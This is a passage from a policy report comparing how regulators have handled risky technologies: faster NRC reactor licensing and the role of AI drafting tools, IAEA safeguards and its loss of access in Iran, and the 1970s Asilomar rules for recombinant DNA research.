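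The whole process took longer than the 18 months shown in the table. TerraPower waited almost two years from application to permit, and nearly 22 months passed between the NRC's acceptance of the application and the final vote. If the executive order's target is measured from acceptance, even this review missed it. The permit covers only construction, so TerraPower must apply again for a licence to operate. The Kemmerer review took about 20 months from application to safety report, compared with the AEC's average of 16.2 months in fiscal 1971, though Kemmerer's design was much less familiar.

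### What AI does in licensing

A company can use AI to write its application, and the NRC can use AI to review it. The Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) reported testing the first use with two national laboratories, Microsoft and a start-up called Everstar. Developers who build a demonstration reactor under the DOE's authority write a safety analysis in the DOE's format, then need another in the NRC's format to sell the reactor commercially. Everstar's software converted one such analysis, for a generic gas-cooled reactor, into the matching parts of an NRC application. It produced 208 pages in a day, which the DOE says usually takes a team four to six weeks, and listed the missing information. An expert checked the result and judged it rigorous.

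This is a large saving on one task, but the comparison is loose. The four to six weeks are a typical figure, not the time a team took on the same document, and the single day excludes the expert's checking. The companies selling the technology were also partners in the test. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) lists a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies as one of the project's near-term priorities, which suggests that checking is a substantial part of the work.

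The list of missing information may matter more than the fast writing. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (2026), Akshay Dave of Argonne National Laboratory analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews and found that exchanges of information, such as the NRC's requests for more material and its audits, dominated the dealings between the agency and applicants. GAO had found much the same at the AEC. Software that finds missing information before a company files could save both sides months.

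The NRC's own use of AI is modest. Its main tools are Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house system called SimplifAI, two of the four entries in its public list of AI uses, according to *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026). Staff use Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents, roughly what the AEC had wanted from CHORDS. The agency has also tried an internal tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant.

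In June 2026 the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening reviews by months (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). To test that, the NRC would have to compare similar reviews done with and without AI. Three months later its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, still described time savings as a hope. In a year's time, she hoped to hear, for example, that inspectors were doing less administrative work and reviewers were finding information faster.

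### Why the reviews got faster

AI came into use too late to explain most of the figures in the table. The NRC introduced SimplifAI in 2025 and approved the NuScale design that May, after a 22-month review. AI may have helped in the last months of the Kemmerer review, but the agency had done much of the work by then.

New rules also came too late to explain the improvement. The NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the executive order in October 2026, after all six reviews. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* (2026) makes this point and credits the new mission that the ADVANCE Act required the agency to adopt. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the NRC started reviewing NuScale in 2023 and Kemmerer two months before the act became law. Pressure from Congress and the White House could have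 sped up the later stages, but it did not start the improvement.

Reusing earlier work clearly helped the NRC in at least one case. Its review of Kairos Power's second Hermes reactor drew on environmental information from its review of the first. The second review came in 43% under its estimate, compared with 6% under for the first. Staff familiarity with the design, also a kind of absorbed knowledge, probably explains some of the difference.

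The October 2026 rule takes this idea much further by letting applicants use test data from DOE and Defense Department demonstration reactors. *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule would let companies bypass independent civilian oversight. They also pointed out that some of the data could be classified and that the two departments may accept different risks. The NRC replied that it would still review every project independently, and added wording to say that its safety standards had not changed. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one. The danger lies in those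 differences, as the AEC learned when manufacturers extrapolated from small plants to large ones. At the Senate hearing in May, Nieh said the NRC would not repeat the DOE's fuel tests, but did not directly answer when asked how it would judge whether the data were valid.

Better applications and earlier contact with applicants are probably a large part of the explanation, though nobody has measured how large. The NRC now encourages companies to discuss problems before they file, and its staff draft parts of the safety evaluation early in a review, while there is still time to fill gaps. Applicants can also give the agency less to review. TerraPower, for example, separated its reactor from the equipment that stores energy and generates electricity, so the NRC did not have to license that equipment.

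Critics worry most that the explanation is lighter scrutiny. The resources spent on Kemmerer are evidence against this, since a superficial review would probably have come in much further below the estimate. They do not rule it out, because an hour of review by a new recruit is not equivalent to an hour by a veteran. Some checks have also become narrower, with the advisory committee now concentrating on new and noteworthy issues.

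Later reviews will be harder to judge from a table like this one, because the NRC is cutting its estimates of time and resources by at least 15% and now sets schedules to fit the executive order. A review that finishes on time may show that the agency has become more efficient, or that it stopped when time ran out. The NRC's workload may also grow. According to a GAO summary of its June 2026 fee rule, the agency acknowledges that capped fees could attract more applications.

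### The dispute over speed and safety

Those who think the NRC was too slow can point to NuScale's earlier design, which Dave's presentation says took seven years and $500 million. The presentation gives a target of 18 months and $10 million. The Inspector General accepts part of this complaint, writing that rules made for large reactors can delay small ones and add expense without a matching gain in safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) says the NRC has already shortened reviews without changing their diligence or substance. This is believable because much of the delay under the AEC did nothing for safety.

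Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf make the opposing case in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They call the 18-month deadline arbitrary because it applies whether or not a design has any safety record. They also object to the order's attack on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is free of risk. International scientific bodies still support the model, and Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the order offers no scientifically supported replacement. If the NRC relaxes radiation limits, it will be changing its safety standard rather than applying the same one faster.

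Guerra and Khlaaf's main argument about AI is that engineers come to understand a plant's dangers by working out why it is safe, and the license application records that understanding. If software writes the application, a company could submit a convincing safety analysis that none of its staff fully understands. Reviewers might then miss subtle errors, because people tend to trust automated output. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a NASA review that found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise the writing of safety arguments. They expect careful checking to take longer than writing the document without AI.

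That last prediction is the weakest part of their case, because it rests partly on a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 19%, and on accuracy tests of older models. AI has improved greatly since then. The argument about understanding does not depend on how accurate the models are, because even a flawless document would not train the engineers who have to run the plant.

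Experiments could settle much of this. The NRC could plant known errors in AI-written and human-written applications and count how many its reviewers catch, while recording the total time spent on writing, checking and correction. It could also ask a separate team to repeat a sample of finished reviews without seeing the first team's conclusions. The critics would have a strong case if the second team kept finding serious problems that the first had missed. If it found few, the extra months in the old schedules were probably wasted.

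TerraPower's application to operate the Kemmerer plant will also help show whether the NRC reviewed the construction application too quickly. A construction permit can leave some safety questions open, so a few late discoveries would be normal. A long list of faults that reviewers could have seen in the original application would suggest a rushed review, and by then TerraPower would have built much of the plant. The Inspector General's office could look for such signs earlier by auditing the reviews, but it faces the 24.2% cut.

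## The International Atomic Energy Agency and its inspectors

The NRC can refuse a licence, and American power companies have to let NRC inspectors in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has much less power over the countries it inspects. Like the old AEC, it promotes nuclear technology and guards against its dangers. Its best-known job is safeguards, the checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Some people want a similar agency for AI, although critics doubt that anyone could keep count of AI models the way inspectors count plutonium.

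### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each country starts by declaring what it has. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) states that Iran must give the agency accounts of its nuclear material, design information for its facilities, and access so that inspectors can verify both.

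Inspectors account for nuclear material by taking a plant's opening stock, adding what arrived, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with what is there now. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". When the material is in whole fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them, and the difference should be zero. It is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Accounting alone cannot rule out that someone has taken enough for a bomb, so inspectors also watch how such a plant operates.

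Inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid measuring everything again on each visit. An inspector measures the containers in a store, seals the door so that nobody can open it without leaving traces, and points a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the camera recorded nothing suspicious, the old measurements still hold. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If a camera stops or a seal breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again, and they may never find out what happened in between.

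The amount of nuclear material that concerns the agency, and how often inspectors need to check it, depend on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which somebody could possibly make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Its "timeliness goals" are how quickly it aims to detect that such an amount is missing.

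| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

A store with 80 kg of separated plutonium, for example, holds ten significant quantities, and inspectors have to confirm every month that none is missing. If the same plutonium were still in spent fuel, they would only have to check every three months, because a government would first have to extract it in a heavily shielded plant.

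Even with monthly checks, a government that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could shape it into bomb parts well before the next one. The agency estimates that this work would take seven to ten days. The checks are meant to deter governments by making it likely that others will find out soon, and they only cover material that inspectors know about.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

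Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, and before 1991 inspectors had found nothing wrong with its declared material. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked the fuel in the declared buildings. Iraqi scientists had worked on enrichment in other buildings at the site.

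Better accounting would not have helped much, since most of Iraq's weapons programme did not rely on declared material. Iraq later admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had also planned to take the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. Frequent checks might have caught that, but they could not have found the secret plants. In theory, the agency could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it had never done so and had little information about where to look.

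The agency first made the changes that its existing powers allowed. In 1992 its 35-country Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections. The board also asked countries to send in plans for new plants earlier. The old rule normally required design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when a plant might be almost finished. Under the new rule, a country reports a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

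Having learned from Iraq, the agency had become better at finding what a country left out, as its work in North Korea soon showed. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from North Korea's nuclear centre and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspicious sites. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency still could not force a government to let inspectors in.

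In May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, the board approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that a country can sign to give inspectors wider access. A country that adopts it must also declare related activities such as uranium mining, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the agency.

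The treaty does not oblige countries to accept the protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 countries with full safeguards agreements had it in force and another 45 did not, according to a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, drawn from the IAEA's annual statement. The IAEA took six years to write the protocol, and 27 years later about a quarter of these countries still did not have it in force. The protocol allows the agency to investigate whether a country has undeclared material, whereas without it the agency can at most conclude that declared material is still in peaceful use. By the end of 2024, the agency had reached a favourable conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries and was still working on 61.

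The protocol also helps the agency ration its effort. In 71 of those 75 countries it uses "integrated safeguards", which let it carry out some routine checks less often. This triage is safer than sorting licence applications by how they look on arrival, because the agency investigates the whole country before it reduces the checks. A government could still pass the investigation and start a secret programme afterwards.

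The agency's most impressive work was also in Iraq. Inspectors returned in late 2002, and in March 2003 they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month. An American survey team then searched the country and concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. In only about three months, the inspectors had correctly answered a question that several intelligence services got wrong. But they had much stronger rights in Iraq than they have in most countries, and Iraq had let them in under threat of invasion.

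### More material and a frozen budget

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Massimo Aparo, who runs its safeguards department, said the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still increasing. Both were already at record levels, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), and the agency expects rapid growth if governments keep their promises to triple nuclear power.

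The IAEA's workload accumulates because inspectors have to keep accounting for plutonium for as long as the material exists. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so it adds to their work every year even if nobody builds a new reactor. The NRC's licensing work doesn't build up in this way, because once the agency has decided an application it can close the file and move on to inspecting the plant. Seals, cameras and remote monitoring help the IAEA a great deal by letting the same inspectors cover more material.

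The IAEA's budget does not grow with its workload. The NRC charges companies for reviewing their applications, but the IAEA relies mainly on its members' dues, and a country that opens a new plant does not automatically pay more. The 2026 regular budget is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. Verification gets €171.4 million, by far the most of any programme, and will get the same amount in 2027.

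The agency had asked for "zero real growth", an increase that only covers inflation. Its members agreed only to "zero nominal growth", which keeps the budget the same in euros. The difference comes to 3.8% a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. By 2027 the verification budget will buy about as much as €159 million did in 2025. The agency had found savings of €4.4 million, less than a tenth of the gap. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, complained in May that the second year's budget also departed from the agreed method of adjusting for prices.

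This policy is about forty years old. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (APLN), a September 2026 article from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, traces it to the Geneva Group, in which the main Western contributors coordinate to restrain spending by UN bodies. In the 1980s the group began to insist on zero real growth in each body's budget, regardless of its work, and it later insisted on zero nominal growth. One of the article's two authors was chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA, so he is hardly neutral about its funding, but the budget documents support the article's main point.

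Governments that wanted particular work done paid for it separately, and the agency has come to rely on these voluntary contributions. For 2026 it listed €159.4 million of activities, across all its programmes, that it could carry out only with such funding. The arrangement is flexible because a donor can pay for a new task without waiting for some 180 members to agree, but it also gives donors influence over what the agency works on. APLN warns that it can weaken the agency's neutrality, which matters because a country under inspection has to believe that the inspectors do not work for its rivals.

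The number of inspectors is less certain. APLN puts it at about 800, but the agency carries out around 3,000 field activities a year, which would be fewer than four per inspector. Inspectors often work in teams and some visits last for days, which may explain part of the low average, but the 800 probably includes many analysts and technicians who rarely visit a plant.

Late payment has recently been a more urgent problem than the size of the budget. In May, the EU (2026) put unpaid contributions at an unprecedented €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025 and enough to pay for almost nine months of verification. In June, director general Rafael Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of the members had not yet paid, according to a second EU statement (2026). The United States and China, which together owe about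 45% of the budget, have both increasingly paid late. A member loses its vote only if it falls more than two years behind, so a large contributor can keep the agency short of cash for a long time without penalty.

The agency did not shut down in August. Its inspectors were working in Iran in mid-September, and in November it told members it was ready to resume full inspections there at short notice. But an organisation that does not know whether it can pay salaries in two months will struggle to hire and train people for the larger workload it expects.

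### Iran since 2021

The agency's knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme shrank in stages. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily, without ratifying it, until February 2021. It then also stopped the practice of reporting new plants as soon as it decided to build them. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had.

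The inspectors continued to check the declared material, and did it well. In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% typical of weapons. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Safeguards did not stop Iran from accumulating this uranium, but other governments knew how much it had.

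On June 12, 2025, the agency's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety.

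Some inspectors soon returned. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for inspections in September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA 2025). They did not get into the damaged ones. On November 20 the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the September agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia and is one of Iran's less worrying sites.

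The agency wants to check highly enriched uranium every month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025). By mid-November 2026 it had missed 17 of these checks. It can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. It does not even know the location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). A late review at the AEC could still be a good one, but delay here destroys information, because inspectors who return will have to reconstruct what happened to the uranium from whatever records and material they find.

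Iran gives a serious reason for refusing. In February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the earlier attacks and the continuing threats. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), in November it objected to further American threats against its nuclear facilities and to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. A government in that position has grounds to fear that an inspector's report could help somebody choose targets. Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility.

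The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. An exception for countries under threat would be easy to abuse, since a government with something to hide could always cite a threat. Iran had also been restricting inspectors for years before the first attacks. It is refusing them access even to undamaged sites, including some it let them visit after those attacks.

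The board can declare that a country has broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council, but neither step gets inspectors into the country's nuclear sites. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The agency has suggested that Iran let inspectors back gradually. Meanwhile it studies commercial satellite images. Early in 2026 these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency cannot tell from them whether the uranium is still inside.

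## Recombinant DNA and the rules scientists wrote, 1973 to 1986

The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to write its Additional Protocol. American biologists moved much faster in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. They formally raised the alarm in the summer of 1973. By the end of February 1975, before the technique was known to have harmed anyone, a federal committee had adopted rules that the biologists had largely written themselves.

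### Why biologists raised the alarm

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher can cut one open with an enzyme, cut DNA from a frog in the same way, and mix the two. Some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher then puts one of these loops into a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA every time it divides. Biologists call the combined molecule recombinant DNA. Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the bacterium usually gains one gene or less, on top of thousands of its own. With this technique, biologists could make as many copies of a gene as they needed to study it, and they later got bacteria to produce human insulin.

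The worry was mainly about the host bacterium, *E. coli*. It is easy to grow, but many strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning work that would have put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. SV40 had already alarmed biologists by contaminating early polio vaccine (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Available data on several million recipients showed no change in their cancer rates.

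By 1973 the technique had become much easier. At a research conference that June, Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. The next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned in the letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem.

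### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to self-copying DNA from bacteria or other viruses. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

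The 1974 pause, a precedent for the 2026 calls to pace AI development, lasted about seven months, and nobody had the power to enforce it. A few years earlier, an NIH virologist, Andrew Lewis, had wanted laboratories to sign an agreement on precautions before they received his hybrid viruses, and Fredrickson reports that a number of researchers failed to honour it. By most accounts, though, the 1974 pause held. It covered only a few experiments and was due for review at a meeting within months. The signatories included Boyer and his partner Stanley Cohen, who had as much to gain as anyone from continuing the experiments.

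About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. They disagreed widely. One panel produced a long list of precautions for work with plasmids. The panel on animal viruses produced two pages, although many people thought the viruses were more dangerous. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without strict rules.

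Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which members of the plasmid panel had handled bacteria that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience. This was a serious weakness because the panel was trying to predict infection. Cohen and Levinthal use the term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to recognize and use new information, and the panel had plenty of it for splicing DNA but much less for infection.

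On the third evening a group of lawyers described how courts might treat a laboratory whose work made somebody ill. One suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the scientists' experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg called for a show of hands on it just before lunch the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, who objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

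The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) let most work resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Copying a frog's DNA, for example, required a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria available. A monkey's DNA was more likely to hide viruses that could infect people, so copying it required a more secure laboratory and bacteria that had trouble multiplying outside it. Some experiments had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The precautions were to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in. This was a sensible response to the problem Collingridge would later describe, since it is much easier to relax a rule than to impose one on an established industry.

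### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued the full version, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, on June 23, 1976. It could act this quickly because it already funded the research and could make the rules a condition of its grants without waiting for Congress. A laboratory that ignored them risked losing its funding. But NIH was also promoting the research it was overseeing, much as the AEC had done with reactors.

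The guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest by how much protection they needed. Part of that protection was physical, in four levels.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain steps |
| P3 | The above, with air flowing inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | All work inside airtight cabinets, through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them |

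The other part was biological, an idea Talbot considers a major advance of the Asilomar meeting. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3 they had to weaken it further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients scarce in nature or making it sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut. They then had to send NIH data on how well the bacteria survived. A weakened bacterium offers some protection even when someone fails to follow the daily procedures that physical barriers depend on.

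The guidelines specified a physical and a biological containment level for each type of experiment. A biosafety committee at each university oversaw its laboratories, while the national committee advised on the rules and on the experiments that needed NIH's approval. This division of labour spared NIH a backlog like the AEC's, even though thousands of laboratories eventually took up the technique. It also meant that researchers' own colleagues did much of the checking. From 1978 each local committee had to include at least two members from outside the institution.

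### Evidence and looser rules

In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, gave NIH's advisers more of the expertise that Asilomar had lacked. It concluded that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson says that the plasmid panel at Asilomar had made similar calculations, but that the debate had moved too fast for people to consider them properly.

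NIH also ran an experiment to try to produce the kind of harm people feared. NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. The test was very sensitive because a tiny dose infects a mouse and the infection is easy to detect from antibodies in the blood. Their team spliced the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and into phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and grew these in weakened *E. coli*. They fed the resulting material to some mice and injected it into others. If the bacteria could release a working virus inside an animal, the mice would develop antibodies. Time's *Doomsday* reported that NIH planned to do such "worst case" work in a sealed trailer behind barbed wire.

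Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect any of the mice, whether the mice ate the bacteria or were injected with them. The team did infect some mice by injecting phages or purified DNA that carried two copies joined end to end, which a mouse's cells can use to reassemble the complete virus. Even this recombinant material was far less infectious than ordinary polyoma virus.

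Most biologists found this reassuring, because splicing the virus into bacteria had made it less dangerous. Susan Wright, a historian of science, thought NIH had designed the test to calm the public. Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting at which one scientist called the choice of experiment "molecular politics, not molecular biology" and another conceded that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense. Grist also claims that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, but the team reported the infected mice in *Science* in 1979. Wright's criticism of the design is stronger, because a test with one virus in a weakened laboratory strain could not show what would happen if somebody added genes to a bacterium that already caused disease.

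The polyoma results do not fully explain the looser rules. NIH made its first big revision in December 1978, before *Science* published those results. The revision lowered the required precautions for most experiments and exempted some altogether. The Falmouth workshop and the growing number of experiments completed without incident probably mattered more.

The revision also made the guidelines easy to change. Anybody could propose an amendment, NIH published it for comment, and the committee voted on it at an open meeting before an official made the final decision. From then until August 1982, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months, almost always to relax them. Marchant's ozone statute, by contrast, had no way to adjust when the science changed. NIH could amend its guidelines so often largely because they were not a statute, which was also why they did not apply to private companies.

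### Private firms, Cambridge and the 1986 framework

The first guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies then applied them to the research they funded, but companies working with their own money could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses, but they could not agree, and no bill reached the floor of either house.

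In 1980 NIH invited companies to follow its guidelines voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 had registered their biosafety committees. Some also asked permission to grow more than ten litres of bacteria at a time, which they needed to do to manufacture insulin. Companies had good reason to want NIH's approval in case anything went wrong, but NIH had no power over those that chose not to take part.

Some cities and states went further. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new laboratory. Two weeks later it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and it later extended the ban. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant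 DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

The city adopted this advice in February 1977. It required laboratories to train their staff and to submit a safety manual to a city committee. In 1981 it extended its rules to large-scale commercial work, as The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported, and made companies pay for professional enforcement staff. Cambridge was therefore regulating local firms, which Congress had been unable to do nationally. The rules do not seem to have driven the industry away. Cambridge Day even credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom, though having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped a great deal.

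By then researchers wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors, where physical containment was impossible. In 1983 NIH approved a test of modified bacteria meant to protect potato plants from frost. A federal appeals court blocked the test in 1985 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects, as the National Environmental Policy Act required. The AEC had lost the Calvert Cliffs case under the same law.

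In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among existing agencies. They would judge a product mainly by its characteristics and intended use rather than by the technique used to make it. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture would regulate crops and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides and certain microbes. These agencies already had authority over private companies, so the government did not need the new law that Congress had failed to pass.

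The drawback was that agencies now had to agree about organisms that more than one of them regulated. The government set up a committee of five agencies to coordinate the work, but by early 1990, Fredrickson writes, the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend until the committee was reformed.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics objected to the narrow agenda during the meeting itself. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". The agenda excluded the genetic alteration of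 human beings and possible abuses of the research.

The organisers had not simply overlooked these subjects. Journalists and scientists were widely discussing human genetic engineering by the early 1970s, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, shows. Berg himself had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the ethics, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes.

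The organisers' best defence is that they had only three and a half days. They barely agreed about laboratory safety, and a debate about the future of human heredity would probably have left them with no rules. That defence is weaker for the years that followed, when NIH had time for a wider discussion. In comments on the draft guidelines, the ethicist Daniel Callahan asked whether scientists had to show that the research was safe or the public had to show that it was harmful. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that society could stop making the pesticide DDT but could not recall an organism that reproduced. NIH's containment levels partly addressed Sinsheimer's worry but hardly addressed Callahan's question.

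On weapons, the organisers could reply that governments were dealing with the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) treats the meeting and the treaty as companion events, the first the work of individual scientists and the second of states. But the treaty had no inspectors. Although a member of the Soviet delegation had told the meeting at its end that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of the treaty.

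Supporters of the Asilomar approach point out that none of the accidents people feared has happened. Fredrickson thought this should not count in the meeting's favour, since nobody there could have known it. The lack of accidents is still evidence about the risk. If only strict containment had prevented disasters, some should have followed once NIH relaxed it, but by 1983 Talbot could report millions of recombinant clones and no demonstrated hazard. People had therefore almost certainly overestimated the danger of ordinary experiments with K-12. The precautions were still reasonable when biologists adopted them, and they delayed some research and required some expensive laboratories.

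After an anniversary summit at Asilomar in February 2025, Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* noted that people now ask whether each powerful new technology, including AI, has reached its "Asilomar moment". *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the same anniversary, argues that Asilomar is the wrong model to copy, because scientists who govern themselves may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually breed distrust.

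That is hard to test over fifty years, but the years just after Asilomar fit it fairly well. Fredrickson, who ran NIH for most of them, describes half a decade of recriminations. In Cambridge, Mayor Alfred Vellucci fought to ban the research, but after the hearings and the residents' report, even he voted to let it continue, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

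## Drug review at the FDA and the fees that pay for it

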